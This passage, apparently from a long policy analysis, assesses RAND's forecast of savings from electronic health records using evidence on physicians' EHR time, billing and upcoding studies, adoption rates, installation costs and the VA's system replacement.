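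The 355 minutes a day come to about 29.6 hours a week. Using the five-second rule, Arndt, Micek and colleagues got 20.5 hours a week for a full-time primary care doctor at the same organisation several years later, in 2019–2020. The later sample also included internists and paediatricians, but workloads were probably rising, so most of the gap must come from the counting rule. The true figure is probably somewhere between the two.

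To check the logs, a medical student watched 14 of the doctors for 63 hours and found that EHR tasks took 40 percent of the observed time, compared with 45 percent in the logs for the hours between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. The two figures agree reasonably well, but the student didn't observe the doctors at home, so the after-hours figures weren't checked.

EHR time was still growing in more recent data. In Wisconsin, it reached 21.8 hours a week for a full-time primary care doctor in 2022–2023, measured by the five-second rule. In the epocrates summary, the national average for primary care rose from 10.6 hours a week in 2019 to 11.3 in 2022, but that average seems to be based on doctors' actual schedules, many of them part-time. The average Wisconsin doctor saw patients for 63 percent of a full-time schedule, which works out to about 14 hours of EHR time a week.

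For doctors of all specialties, *National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties* gives nearly six hours per eight hours of scheduled appointments. About 3.4 of those hours fall within the scheduled time, according to AMA's *Five physician specialties that spend the most time in the EHR*, which describes data on 200,081 physicians from late 2021 and early 2022. (The AMA is the American Medical Association, the main doctors' organisation. It employs Sinsky, who worked on both Wisconsin studies, and it campaigns for less paperwork.)

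The hours had not come down by 2026. RheumNow reports on a study that tracked the use of AI scribes, software that listens to a visit and drafts the note, at five hospitals for more than two years. Clinicians who used them spent 13 fewer minutes a day in the EHR (3 percent) and 16 fewer on documentation (10 percent). Those percentages imply that they started from about seven hours in the EHR, including more than two and a half hours of documentation, presumably per eight hours of appointments. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026) puts the average clinician's week at 57 hours, with 7 hours of administrative work. The 7-hour figure is far lower than the logs show, so it apparently leaves out much of the time spent on notes and orders.

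### The same software in other countries

Arndt and colleagues called the EHR only one of several causes of the workload, along with regulation, scrutiny of costs and quality, and organisations that gave clerical tasks to doctors. If rules and payment are the real problem, it is unfair to blame the software for these hours.

A comparison between countries gives some support to this view. *Assessment of Electronic Health Record Use Between US and Non-US Health Systems* (Holmgren et al., 2021) used logs from January to August 2019 to compare clinicians using Epic's software in the United States with those using it in Canada, Europe, the Middle East and Oceania.

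| Task | United States (minutes a day) | Other countries (minutes a day) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 40.7 | 30.7 | 10.0 |
| Orders | 19.5 | 8.75 | 10.75 |
| Messages | 12.5 | 4.8 | 7.7 |
| Reviewing records | 17.6 | 14.8 | 2.8 |
| **All EHR use** | **90.2** | **59.1** | **31.1** |

These totals are much lower than the Wisconsin totals because they cover all specialties, include only active use and apparently do not scale part-time work up to a full day.

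American clinicians spent about 50% more time on the software than the others did. Both groups used the same product, so the extra 31 minutes must come from something else, such as billing rules, the division of work between doctors and staff, or the way American organisations set up the software. Messages explain a quarter of the gap, with the Americans receiving 33.8 a day and the others 12.8. Doctors may also have seen different numbers of patients in a day, which would affect every row of the table.

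Clinicians abroad, who don't deal with American billing, also spend the remaining 59 minutes. Some of that time replaces time they would have spent on paper, but how much is unknown. In the Wishard trial, which took place long before the federal subsidies and patient portals, order entry took doctors an extra half hour per shift. So the software itself probably adds time, and American conditions add more.

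The distinction matters more for deciding what to fix than for judging RAND's forecast, because RAND was forecasting savings for American doctors, who had to bill American insurers. Several of the added demands also depend on the software. For example, no regulator could ask for a monthly count of patients with a ticked box if the records were on paper.

### The 2021 change in billing rules

A change in billing rules offers a partial test of their effect on documentation time. Until the end of 2020, the billing code for an office visit depended partly on how much of the patient's history and physical examination the doctor had written down, which gave doctors a reason to fill notes with detail. Since January 2021, doctors have been able to choose the code by the complexity of their decisions or by the total time they spent on the patient that day, including time spent on the note. If billing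 rules were the main reason for the documentation burden, doctors should have spent noticeably less time on notes after the change.

They didn't in Wisconsin. The table uses the figures from *More Tethered to the EHR*, all per eight hours of scheduled appointments. The minutes per visit come from dividing the averages.

| Period | Minutes on notes | Visits | Minutes on notes per visit | All EHR minutes |
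|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 – February 2020 | 124.6 | 15.4 | 8.1 | 362.9 |
| June 2020 – March 2021 | 122.0 | 13.1 | 9.3 | 366.1 |
| May 2021 – March 2022 | 129.0 | 14.4 | 9.0 | 383.6 |
| April 2022 – March 2023 | 127.5 | 15.1 | 8.4 | 391.3 |

Doctors spent 2.3 percent more time on notes in the last year than before the pandemic, and the total rose by 7.8 percent. Time per visit has fallen by 9 percent since the first pandemic year, but that year is a poor baseline for judging the reform because doctors saw fewer patients and many appointments took place by video. Compared with the last year before the pandemic, doctors still spent slightly more time on the note for each visit.

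This is a weak test because it covers one organisation, has no comparison group, and coincided with the pandemic, which changed much else. It also measures time rather than length, so the notes may have become shorter without becoming quicker to write. This is plausible because the old rules rewarded standard paragraphs on history and examination, which the software already inserted with a click. Leaving them out saves more time for the reader than for the writer.

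Nearly all of the growth was in tasks other than writing notes. Time spent on orders rose by 23.1 minutes (59 percent), on the inbox by 14.0 minutes and on chart review by 7.2 minutes. With notes included, these increases add up to 47 minutes, but total EHR time rose by only 28, so doctors must have spent about 19 minutes less on other screens. Some of the apparent growth in orders could therefore be old work that is now logged in a different category. Either way, a billing reform that affects only the note can do little to reduce the time doctors spend on other EHR work.

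### Paying someone else to type

Some practices hired human scribes to do the typing. A scribe sits in the examining room and writes the note while the doctor talks to the patient, and some scribes also prepare orders for the doctor to sign. In effect, the practice employs a transcriptionist again, but now for the whole clinic session.

*Frontline Account* describes a pilot of such assistants, called Physician Partners, at an academic medical centre in late 2013. Three geriatricians saved 88 minutes per four-hour session and two general internists saved 92. For the geriatricians, 48 of those minutes came from shorter visits and the rest from less work before and after the session. The doctors logged the work outside the session themselves and knew the pilot's purpose, so the reported savings may be somewhat too high. The sample of five doctors is also very small.

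Suppose an assistant costs $20 an hour, including benefits. A four-hour session then costs the practice $80 and frees an hour and a half of the doctor's time, worth $120 at $80 an hour. The practice gains financially if the doctor uses that time to see more patients. If the doctor goes home earlier instead, that is also a good outcome, but the practice has added $80 to its costs.

At the same rate, a full-time assistant costs about $40,000 a year, nearly eight times the roughly $5,200 a year per physician that RAND had expected an EHR to save on transcription. Most doctors never got a full-time assistant, so this comparison can't be used to estimate the cost for the whole country.

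### What half an hour a day would cost

Nobody has measured how much more time the average American doctor spends on an EHR than the same doctor would spend on paper today. A rough calculation can still show whether the cost is large enough to matter. It uses 2005 prices, to match RAND's forecast, and four assumptions:

- The EHR costs each doctor an extra 30 minutes per working day. The Wishard trial found 33 minutes for orders alone. The gap between American and foreign clinicians is also about 31 minutes, though that compares two groups of EHR users.
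- A doctor works 220 days a year, so the extra time is 110 hours.
- About 700,000 physicians treat patients, roughly the number in 2005.
- An hour of a doctor's time is worth $80, which corresponds to $200,000 a year for 2,500 hours of work.

On these assumptions, doctors nationwide spend an extra 77 million hours a year, worth about $6.2 billion. RAND forecast combined savings of $6.1 billion on transcription, chart pulls and hospital records. The doctors' extra time would cancel those savings even if they were fully achieved.

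The estimated cost is proportional to the extra time. Fifteen extra minutes a day per doctor would cost $3.1 billion, and a full hour would cost $12.3 billion. To cancel the $80.9 billion in RAND's ten categories, the EHR would have to add more than six and a half hours to every doctor's day. Documentation therefore can't explain most of the missing savings, and the forecasts for hospital stays and nursing time would have failed even if doctors had spent no extra time on it.

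Much depended on the assumption that the loss would end after three months. For a doctor who works 2,500 hours a year, a 15 percent loss over three months is about 94 hours. An extra half hour of documentation a day adds up to the same amount in ten months and continues for as long as the doctor practises.

Like RAND's savings on nursing time, the $6.2 billion measures hours, not spending. That time adds to spending when doctors hire help, and patients wait longer when doctors see fewer people. The Wisconsin doctors reduced their clinical schedules by 5 percent over the four years, though the study can't show that the EHR was the reason.

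When physicians see fewer patients, their EHR work doesn't shrink in proportion. *Changes In Primary Care Physicians' Electronic Health Record Patterns* (2026) compared 772 primary care doctors who had cut their monthly visits by at least a tenth with 16,477 who had not. A year later, the first group's visits had fallen by 32.6 percent relative to the others, but their EHR time by only 21.2 percent. Patients can still send messages and need prescriptions in months when they have no appointment.

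## Electronic records and higher billing

Insurers may pay more for the same care after a doctor buys an EHR, because the payment depends on the doctor's note and the software makes long notes easy to produce. RAND's formula did not include this effect. Estimates of the extra cost to Medicare for hospital stays run from nothing to about $1 billion a year, less than 1 percent of what Medicare pays hospitals. Researchers know much less about the extra cost in doctors' offices and emergency rooms, where most of the early complaints came from.

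### How a longer note raises the payment

Medicare has five codes for an office visit by a returning patient. Until 2021 the code usually depended on the patient's history, the physical examination and the difficulty of the decision, and the note had to reach a given level on two of the three. A doctor could therefore bill a visit with an easy decision under a higher code by recording enough history and a thorough enough examination.

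Suppose a patient comes in with a sore throat. On paper, the doctor writes that it has lasted three days, that the throat is red and that the patient should rest. In an EHR, she opens a template for sore throats, which fills in normal findings for the heart, lungs and abdomen. She copies the family history and past illnesses from the previous visit. Some systems then alert her that one more entry would support the next higher billing code. The longer note supports a higher bill, although the patient gets the same advice.

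Medicare's rules did not allow all of this, because Medicare pays only for work that the patient's problem calls for. Stephen Levinson, who wrote a textbook on medical coding, argued in the Center for Public Integrity's *Growth of electronic medical records eases path to inflated bills* (2012) that information copied from an earlier visit often does not meet that requirement. But when a note lists findings from an abdominal exam, an auditor who suspects that the doctor never did the exam has little evidence to prove it.

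The lowest of the five codes paid about $20 in 2012, according to the Center for Public Integrity, and the highest paid roughly $100 more. The four steps between them averaged about $25, though they were uneven. A doctor who sees 15 patients a day for 220 days has 3,300 visits a year. If one visit in five moves up one level, the practice earns $16,500 more a year at Medicare's rates, without cutting any jobs. That is over three times the roughly $5,200 that RAND expected an EHR to save on transcription.

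Companies that sold EHRs knew that the software could raise billing. One predicted a rise of one billing level on every visit, worth up to $225,000 a year. At $25 per level, that would take 9,000 visits a year, or 41 every working day, so the company was either counting several doctors, using the higher fees of private insurers or exaggerating. Another company cited a Utah practice that had gained $26 per visit, almost exactly one level. HIMSS, the trade association that had helped set up the center behind Walker and colleagues' savings estimate, published a guide that told doctors to count "increased coding" among the benefits.

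Hospital payments rise in larger steps. In 2012 Medicare paid an average of $4,865 for a stay with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition, and about $7,900 if the record also listed a major complication or second illness. *Does the Adoption of EMR Systems Inflate Medicare Reimbursements?*, a conference paper by Ganju, Atasoy and Pavlou, uses this example to show how much one line in the record can add to a payment. The Carlson School of Management's *Audit helps curb misuse of hospital patient record systems* describes how such a line might get into the record. A doctor fills in a chart from a template for tuberculosis, and the template also lists heart disease. If nobody deletes the entry, the hospital bills for a sicker patient than it treated.

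The 2021 change in billing rules removed much of the reward for padding office notes, but hospital payments still depend on which diagnoses the record contains.

### Fuller records, upcoding and sicker patients

Suppose a hospital bills Medicare for 100 stays with this lung disease, 20 of them with a major complication. After it installs an EHR, the number with a major complication rises to 24, and Medicare pays about $12,000 more.

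Perhaps four of those patients would always have had respiratory failure, which the doctors treated but did not describe in words that the billing staff could use. In that case Medicare had been paying less than its own rules required. Or perhaps a template added a condition that the four patients did not have. That is upcoding, whether or not anyone intended it, though only deliberate upcoding is fraud. A third possibility is that the hospital now attracts sicker patients, in which case it also spends more on treating them. All of these look the same on a claim. (A hospital might also do more for the same patients, but then the insurer at least gets something for its money.)

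Doctors' groups attributed the higher billing to more accurate coding. Robert Tennant, a lobbyist for large medical practices, told the Center for Public Integrity that he preferred the term "correct code" to "upcode", because doctors with paper charts often billed too little for fear that their notes would not support more. The health department's research agency took the same view in 2009, when it wrote that electronic records could let doctors bill higher fees. The government was therefore telling doctors that the technology could raise their revenue, while expecting it to lower Medicare's spending.

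There is good evidence that hospitals had left money unclaimed. Sacarny (2018), in *Adoption and Learning Across Hospitals*, studied a 2008 change in Medicare's rules that let hospitals raise their Medicare revenue by over 2 percent just by always stating which type of heart failure a patient had. Hospitals captured only about half of that gain. Four-fifths of the variation between them came from how well they could get the details from their doctors, which a prompt on a screen could plausibly improve. If the patient does have the type stated, the higher bill is correct, but Medicare still pays more than it did before.

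The distinction is less clear for office visits. A doctor might listen to the heart of every patient with a sore throat because the template has a box for it. Her note is true because she did the work she bills for, but the patient may not have needed the examination.

### The controversy of 2012

Experts had warned the government years earlier. In 2005 a panel of the American Health Information Management Association wrote that payers would face more fraud unless the new systems had controls against it. In May 2007 a 23-member group that the health department had asked to recommend such controls advised against approving software that tells doctors which extra entries would raise the billing code. Donald Simborg, who led the group, told the Center for Public Integrity that officials had ignored the report "for fear of a physician backlash". Robert Kolodner, who headed the federal programme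 at the time, said instead that officials were certain the savings would be so large that billing abuse, though it needed watching, should not be the main issue. If he is right, confidence in the forecast was one reason nobody guarded against billing abuse, which was among the forecast's larger omissions.

The Center, a nonprofit news organisation, published its investigation on 19 September 2012. Its reporters found thousands of doctors who consistently billed at higher levels than their colleagues, often with little evidence that they had given more care. Some of the steepest billing increases were in emergency rooms. The reporters also described a Medicare audit of emergency rooms in Texas and Oklahoma, which concluded that $45.14 of every $100 was "paid in error". In one case, a woman with mild to moderate abdominal pain had a urinary tract infection and went home the same day. Her record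 included findings from an examination of her testicles. The hospital billed the highest code, which is for immediate threats to life, and auditors thought it should have been two levels lower.

That is very strong evidence that software wrote part of a note and nobody read it. But an error rate for emergency rooms in two states does not show how much of the error came from the software.

The New York Times followed two days later with a report by Reed Abelson, Julie Creswell and Griff Palmer. News and Society's *Medicare Billing Rises at Hospitals With Electronic Records* (2012) reproduces their main finding, that hospitals received $1 billion more from Medicare in 2010 than five years earlier, at least partly because they had changed the billing codes for emergency patients. Booth's *The Use of Electronic Health Records Is Increasing Medicare Billing* mentions two hospitals from the same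 report where the share of patients billed at the highest rate rose by over 40 percent when they adopted EHRs. The reporters picked these two hospitals because they stood out, so their increases don't show what happened at a typical hospital.

The heads of the Departments of Justice and Health and Human Services, Eric Holder and Kathleen Sebelius, then warned hospitals in a letter not to use electronic forms to pad their bills, according to WGBH's *What looks like overcharging by your hospital might not be* (2014). The American Hospital Association answered that hospitals took seriously their duty to bill properly.

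Earlier in 2012, the health department's inspector general had reported on how doctors' billing changed between 2001 and 2010. *The Effect of Adoption of an Electronic Health Record on Duplicate Testing* cites the report's main results, a 17 percent increase in use of the two highest codes for office visits and a 21 percent increase in use of the top code in emergency rooms. The paper also cites a 47 percent rise in Medicare payments to hospitals that had received federal money for an EHR, compared with 32 percent at hospitals without one.

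These figures make the suspicion reasonable, but they are weak evidence that EHRs caused the higher billing. Only 10 to 15 percent of doctors had an EHR in the middle of the decade, so much of the shift to higher codes probably had other causes, such as more chronic illness or better training in billing. The comparison between 47 and 32 percent does not adjust for other differences between the hospitals, and those that qualified first for federal money may well have been better run, including in their billing departments.

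### Comparing adopters with other hospitals

Julia Adler-Milstein of the University of Michigan and Ashish Jha of Harvard published a more careful comparison in 2014. They began with different expectations. Jha told WGBH that the news reports had not surprised him, while Adler-Milstein suspected that hospitals were already billing as much as they could.

Researchers matched 393 hospitals that adopted a basic EHR between 2008 and 2010 with 782 similar hospitals that did not. They mainly compared changes in the case-mix index, the average payment weight of a hospital's Medicare stays, which rises when the hospital records more severe illness. The index rose by 0.066 at the adopters and 0.065 at the others, according to Healthcare Economist's *Do EHRs increase upcoding* (2014). MDedge's *EHR use hasn't sent Medicare payments soaring* reports that Medicare's payment per stay rose by $849 at the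 adopters and $945 at the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

Adler-Milstein and Jha also looked separately at the hospitals with the strongest reasons to bill more, including for-profit hospitals and those with many Medicare patients. They found the same result, according to the University of Michigan's *Electronic health records don't increase Medicare fraud, study finds* (2014). They concluded that a large campaign against fraud involving EHRs would probably not save much.

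The comparison is strong evidence against a large effect on payments, but it can't rule out a small one. Given the reported p-value of 0.673, the true effect could be anywhere from about $540 less to $350 more per stay. With about 10.9 million Medicare stays a year, an extra $350 per stay would cost $3.8 billion annually. The researchers' explanation also fits poorly with Sacarny's finding that hospitals were collecting only half of the money available for heart failure.

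Gautam Gowrisankaran, Keith Joiner and Jianjing Lin (2016) studied Medicare's payment reform of October 2007, which split many diagnosis groups by severity and paid hospitals more for recording complications. They compared hospitals with and without an EHR, before and after the reform, for surgical patients and for medical patients. If hospitals were using EHRs to inflate bills, recorded complications should have increased most where they raised payment most. The researchers found no significant evidence of this.

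They did find that hospitals with an EHR reported more severe illness among medical patients, relative to surgical patients, after the reform. They inferred that the software had made complete recording easier when the details are scattered through many notes. They estimated that this fuller coding could cost Medicare about $690 million a year, so higher billing could be expensive even if it reflected only more complete records.

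### What changes when auditors can check

Medicare's Recovery Audit Program offers another way to tell fuller recording from upcoding. Under the program, private companies review past claims and keep roughly 9 to 12.5 percent of the improper payments they identify. The audits started in California, Florida and New York in 2005, expanded to Arizona, Massachusetts and South Carolina in 2007, and covered the whole country from 2010. Correct higher codes should survive an audit, so hospitals would have no reason to stop using them when audits begin.

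Ganju, Atasoy and Pavlou found in *Do Electronic Health Record Systems Increase Medicare Reimbursements?* (2022) that hospitals reported more complex patients after they installed order entry, enough to raise Medicare's payments by an estimated $1 billion a year. The increase was smaller where auditors worked, and auditors who could recognise templates and copied text reduced it the most.

Ganju (2019), in *Health Insurance and the Role of Health IT Systems*, reported figures from a working version, based on hospitals in Arizona, Florida, Kentucky and Maryland from 2004 to 2013. Without audits, the share of patients coded with a major complication rose by 4.2 percentage points after a hospital installed order entry. With audits, it fell by 0.6 points, which could be chance. In a separate test, the share jumped in the year of installation, with no clear rise in the years before, so the software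 is a better explanation than an existing trend.

In the conference paper, Ganju and colleagues also tested whether order entry attracts sicker patients. If it did, neighbouring hospitals would lose those patients and their case-mix index would fall, but the researchers found no such fall.

This is the best evidence that some of the extra coding was upcoding, but there are several reasons for caution:

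- In the conference paper, which used national data on 2,320 hospitals, the case-mix index was slightly lower (by 0.005) where audits were possible. But audits did not weaken the effect of order entry, which raised the index by 0.004 with or without them. The later result may come from a better measure of complications, but it evidently depends on which measure and which hospitals the researchers use.
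- Kentucky and Maryland supplied most of the unaudited years. Maryland set its own hospital rates and was outside Medicare's national formula, so it is an odd place from which to estimate Medicare's costs.
- Fighting an audit costs a hospital time and money. Some hospitals may have stopped using codes that were correct but likely to attract attention, in which case a fall under audit doesn't prove that the codes were false.

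Joiner and Lin (2025), in *Shall we blame health IT for Medicare overpayments?*, examined 3.5 million audits of hospital claims between 2009 and 2015, at about 70 percent of American hospitals. Medicare's underpayments were 11.7 percent lower at hospitals with advanced EHRs, and overpayments were no higher, according to UMass Amherst's *Study of Medicare Claims Finds Electronic Medical Records Boost Hospital Bottom Lines*. Among for-profit hospitals, underpayments were 49.6 percent lower at those with advanced EHRs.

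The fall in underpayments is what we would expect if EHRs help hospitals record everything, but the effect is modest in dollars. Ganju and colleagues report that the auditors returned $120 million to providers in fiscal year 2011, so an 11.7 percent fall would be worth about $14 million among the claims they checked.

The finding on overpayments is harder to interpret, because an auditor compares the bill with the record. If a template inserts an examination that never took place, the bill and the record match, and an auditor who cannot recognise template text will find nothing wrong. This may be why the auditors' skill mattered so much in Ganju, Atasoy and Pavlou's results. Some upcoding could therefore occur without auditors detecting overpayments, but probably not the crude kind in the Texas and Oklahoma audit.

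### Why the results differ

The estimates are closer than the headlines about them. Here they are as extra Medicare payments per hospital stay, with the national totals simply divided by 10.9 million stays:

| Study | Technology | Extra payment per stay |
|---|---|---|
| Adler-Milstein and Jha (2014) | Basic EHR | −$96, with a range from about −$540 to +$350 |
| Ganju and colleagues, conference paper | Order entry | +$34 |
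| Gowrisankaran, Joiner and Lin (2016) | EHR after the 2007 reform | About +$63 |
| Ganju and colleagues (2022) | Order entry | About +$91 |

Every figure in the last column falls inside the range around Adler-Milstein and Jha's estimate. Medicare paid an average of about $12,400 per stay in 2010, so even $91 is less than 1 percent of that, and a difference that small can easily go undetected in a comparison of about 1,200 hospitals.

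The researchers also studied different software in different years. Adler-Milstein and Jha compared hospitals that adopted a basic EHR, a package of several functions, with hospitals that did not. Ganju and colleagues studied order entry alone, the function that contains the templates. Some hospitals without a basic EHR may already have had order entry, which would make Adler-Milstein and Jha's two groups more alike. In the conference paper, a central store of patient data had no effect on the case-mix index by itself. Hospitals that adopted an EHR in 2009 or 2010 were using it just as the audits became national, so there would have been less upcoding to find if auditors do restrain it.

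In Adler-Milstein and Jha's study, the case-mix index rose by about 0.065 in both groups of hospitals, roughly 16 times the effect of order entry in the conference paper. Something other than the EHR must have caused most of that rise. The 2007 reform gave every hospital a reason to record more complications, with or without a new EHR, and treating the least sick patients without admitting them also raises the index.

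More importantly, none of these studies tests the billing for office and emergency room visits that reporters wrote about in 2012. Hospitals employ professional coders to review the record of each stay, and did so for decades before they bought EHRs. In an office, the doctor often picks the code herself, fewer people check it, and she has more to gain from a prompt by the software. Medicare spent more than $33.5 billion on office visits and similar services in 2010, so each 1 percent rise in the average payment would cost it about $335 million a year. Finding no effect on bills for hospital stays does not rule out such a rise. It seems quite likely that the effect was larger in offices and emergency rooms, but there are no good comparisons of practices before and after adoption.

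### What higher billing does to a savings forecast

When a visit is billed one level higher without any change in the care, Medicare and the patient together pay the doctor $25 more. Economists call this a transfer because it uses no extra labour or supplies, and a forecast of the resources medicine uses could reasonably ignore it.

But politicians had promised lower *spending*, and RAND had expected Medicare alone to save about $23 billion a year. An extra $1 billion in hospital payments would cancel about 4 percent of that. So higher billing explains little of the gap between RAND's forecast and what happened, unless the effect in doctors' offices was very large. The Congressional Budget Office's estimate was much more exposed. It expected the HITECH Act to save Medicare $4.5 billion over 2011–2019, or about half a billion a year, and $1 billion of extra billing would cancel that twice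 over. (The two figures don't cover quite the same hospitals, since the budget office counted only adoption that the Act caused.)

Medicare can get some of the money back by lowering its rates for all hospitals, as it did after the 2007 reform. Some of the extra money for hospitals that code more thoroughly then comes from hospitals that code less thoroughly. This gives every hospital a reason to keep up with the others' coding, even if hospitals as a whole gain nothing.

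That competition uses up resources. Hospitals pay coders, consultants and software companies to find every complication, and Medicare pays auditors to challenge what they find. The audit programme corrected $3.75 billion of improper payments in 2013, according to Ganju and colleagues. At a fee of 9 to 12.5 percent, the auditors would have earned about $340 million to $470 million. Hospitals also spent money on responding to audits and appealing them. Only part of this spending relates to EHRs. In the pilot years, wrong codes accounted for a quarter of the improper payments, and the rest involved other problems, such as care that Medicare considered unnecessary.

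In *Administrative Costs Associated With Physician Billing and Insurance-Related Activities*, Tseng, Kaplan and colleagues (2018) measured the cost of producing an ordinary bill at a large academic health system with a certified EHR. They interviewed 27 administrators and 34 physicians in 2016 and 2017 to map each step in the billing process. They then estimated how many minutes each step took and multiplied that by the cost per minute of the person doing the work, including overheads. The total was about $20 for a primary care visit and about $215 for an inpatient operation.

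At $20 a visit, billing for a doctor with 3,300 visits a year costs $66,000. The $20 is also nearly as much as a practice gains when it bills a visit one level higher. An academic health system may well have higher costs than a small practice, so it would be wrong to apply these numbers to the whole country.

The researchers found no obvious waste, such as two people doing the same task or highly paid staff doing simple ones. AJMC's *Study* summarises their conclusion that the EHR could generate a bill automatically, but doctors still had to spend time on coding and on documentation unrelated to treatment. In the Duke-Margolis Center for Health Policy's *Electronic Health Records Don't Reduce Administrative Costs*, Barak Richman, one of the researchers, blamed insurers' differing requirements. If each insurer requires different information before it pays, somebody has to know the differences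 and deal with the rejected claims, however good the software is.

The title of that article goes further than the study, which had no comparison with paper records. The same bill might have cost $15 or $25 to produce on paper. The study does show that billing was still expensive at a well-equipped organisation more than a decade after the forecasts. Walker and colleagues had forecast savings of $20.1 billion a year on billing and claims.

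## What the systems cost and whether total spending fell

RAND predicted the spread of EHRs quite well. It underestimated what the systems would cost doctors' offices, but that error was small next to the savings it expected. Most studies that followed hospitals found that total costs stayed the same or rose slightly after the hospitals installed an EHR. The best study of doctors' offices found that outpatient costs were about 3 percent lower with EHRs than they would have been without them.

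### How many providers adopted an EHR

ONC, the federal office that grew out of the coordinator's post Bush created in 2004, publishes adoption rates from 2008 onwards. The table compares these rates with the two forecasts.

| | Hospitals | Office-based physicians |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's forecast for about 2019 | 90% | 90% |
| Congressional Budget Office's forecast for 2019, with the HITECH Act | 70% | 90% |
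| Actual, 2008 | 9% | 17% |
| Actual, 2014 | 76% | 51% |
| Actual, 2018 | 98% | 82% |
| Actual, 2024 | over 99% | 91% |

Hospitals passed 90 percent adoption ahead of RAND's schedule, and physicians reached it about five years late. The physician figures are a little less reliable because ONC changed its measure. Until 2014 it counted physicians whose system had a set list of functions, and from 2016 it counted those who said their system was federally certified. Some of the jump from 51 percent in 2014 to 77 percent in 2016 may come from that change. For hospitals, the two measures gave nearly the same result in 2018.

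The shortfall in adoption among physicians had little effect on the savings. If RAND's other numbers had been right, adoption of 82 percent instead of 90 would have reduced the savings in doctors' offices by about $2 billion a year. RAND expected almost three-quarters of its efficiency savings to come from hospitals, where adoption was higher than forecast.

In 2013, slow adoption was still a reasonable explanation for the missing savings. *What It Will Take to Achieve the As-Yet-Unfulfilled Promises* (Kellermann and Jones, 2013), a set of slides on RAND's reassessment, reported that 40 percent of doctors and 27 percent of hospitals had at least a basic system. Kellermann and Jones thought RAND's original analysis was sound and expected the benefits to follow once its conditions were met. Five years later, hospitals had met the condition on adoption, but not necessarily those on data exchange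 and effective use.

The subsidies caused a good part of the increase. *HITECH Act Drove Large Gains in Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption* (Adler-Milstein and Jha, 2017) compared hospitals that could get the federal payments with those that could not, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals. Adoption at eligible hospitals rose by 3.2 percentage points a year before the payments and 14.2 afterwards, compared with 0.1 and 3.3 at the others. This suggests that the payments added about 8 points a year, or roughly 40 over five years. The budget office had expected the Act to add 25 points by 2019. The 40-point estimate is approximate because rehabilitation hospitals differ greatly from general hospitals, but the Act probably raised hospital adoption more than the budget office had forecast.

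### What doctors' offices and hospitals paid

RAND expected a system for a doctor's office to cost about $22,000 per doctor. *The Financial and Nonfinancial Costs of Implementing Electronic Health Records in Primary Care Practices* (Fleming, Culler and colleagues, 2011) measured the actual cost at 26 primary care practices in a north Texas network. An average five-doctor practice spent about $162,000 ($32,400 per doctor) to install the system and another $85,500 ($17,100 per doctor) to run it in the first year. Inflation since 2005 explains about a third of the gap between $22,000 and $32,400.

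The time needed to get started was closer to what RAND had assumed. Doctors, nurses and office staff at the Texas practices spent 134 hours per doctor preparing to use the system, while RAND's allowance for lost productivity comes to about 94 hours per doctor. The 134 hours include the time of staff who are paid less than doctors, so the two may cost about the same. A team from the network and the practice spent another 611 hours on each installation.

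The running costs matter more over the long term. RAND forecast a cost of $17.2 billion over 15 years, or about $54,000 for each of the roughly 320,000 doctors it expected to buy a system. The Texas practices spent nearly that much per doctor by the end of the first year. If the average buyer used a system for half of the 15 years at the Texas rates, the national cost would be about $51 billion, three times the forecast. One network's first-year costs are weak evidence for a national figure, and running costs may well fall once staff know the system. But even $51 billion would have reduced RAND's net savings in doctors' offices only from $142 billion to about $108 billion, if the forecast savings had occurred.

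RAND forecast that electronic records would cost hospitals $97.4 billion over 15 years, or somewhat under $30 million for each hospital it expected to adopt them. Some large organisations have paid far more. Partners HealthCare, the Boston network that supplied several of RAND's savings figures, spent about $1.2 billion on a new system in the mid-2010s, the Boston Globe reported in 2015. Partners had about ten hospitals, so that comes to more than $100 million each, although the system also served thousands of doctors outside the hospitals. Partners' spending is a poor guide to what a small rural hospital paid, but it illustrates the easily forgotten cost of replacing a system, since Partners already had electronic records.

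The federal government paid part of these bills. An earlier ONC summary reported that 4,400 hospitals, or 87 percent of the total, had received at least one incentive payment. *Death by 1,000 Clicks* (Schulte and Fry, 2019) put the cost of the whole programme at $36 billion. The budget office had forecast $32.7 billion by 2019 after subtracting penalties, which was fairly accurate. Adding the $36 billion to what providers spent would count it twice, because they used it to pay for the same systems.

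### Replacing the system at Veterans Affairs

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs its own hospitals for more than 9 million veterans, has had electronic records for over 30 years. Its system, VistA, is expensive to maintain and exchanges data poorly with other organisations. The VA gave up on three attempts to modernise it before starting a fourth in 2017, according to *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization* (Harris, 2026), testimony by a GAO director. This time the VA bought a commercial system from Cerner, one of the sponsors of RAND's 2005 study. Oracle bought Cerner in 2022.

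The estimates have changed several times:

| Date | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $10 billion | Maximum value of the original contract |
| 2022 | $49.8 billion | Independent estimate: $32.7 billion for 13 years of installation and $17.1 billion for 15 years of upkeep |
| September 2026 | $48 billion | The VA's own estimate: $37 billion to finish installation by 2031 and $11 billion for upkeep |
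| November 2026 | $56.5 billion | The VA's latest estimate |

The $10 billion figure covers only the contract with the supplier, so it is misleading to say that the project's cost has risen from $10 billion to $48 billion. The VA also pays for networks, its own staff and management. Oliverio reports in *VA Said Electronic Health Record Modernization Would Cost $10 Billion* that the contract's maximum value is now about $27 billion, though the VA may not spend all of it. That is still a large overrun, nearly triple the original figure, and at a hearing in September the VA's deputy secretary could not explain why it had happened. Federal auditors are still waiting for the calculations behind the $56.5 billion figure (Oliverio, 2026, *VA raised Oracle's contract cap to $27B*).

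By March 2025 the VA had committed $13.84 billion, and only six sites were using the new system. The VA had stopped installing the system in 2023 because doctors and patients reported that it was not working well. According to GAO's *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization* (November 2026), 13 more sites switched in 2026 and the VA plans another 26 for 2027. VA officials told GAO that the first four of the 2026 sites were generally serving veterans as well as before, but a survey of users is not finished.

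At $56.5 billion, the project will cost about $6,300 per veteran. RAND forecast a cost of $120.6 billion for the whole country, which combined the hospital and office costs above with $6 billion for connecting the systems. That was about $400 per American, or roughly $700 in today's prices. Veterans need more care than most people, the VA's figure covers more years, and government projects of this size often go badly, so the VA's costs don't show what an ordinary hospital pays. But RAND assumed that each provider would move from paper to an EHR once. The VA is paying for a second system, and most of the savings from giving up paper, such as fewer chart pulls, came with the first.

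### Why the rise in national spending settles little

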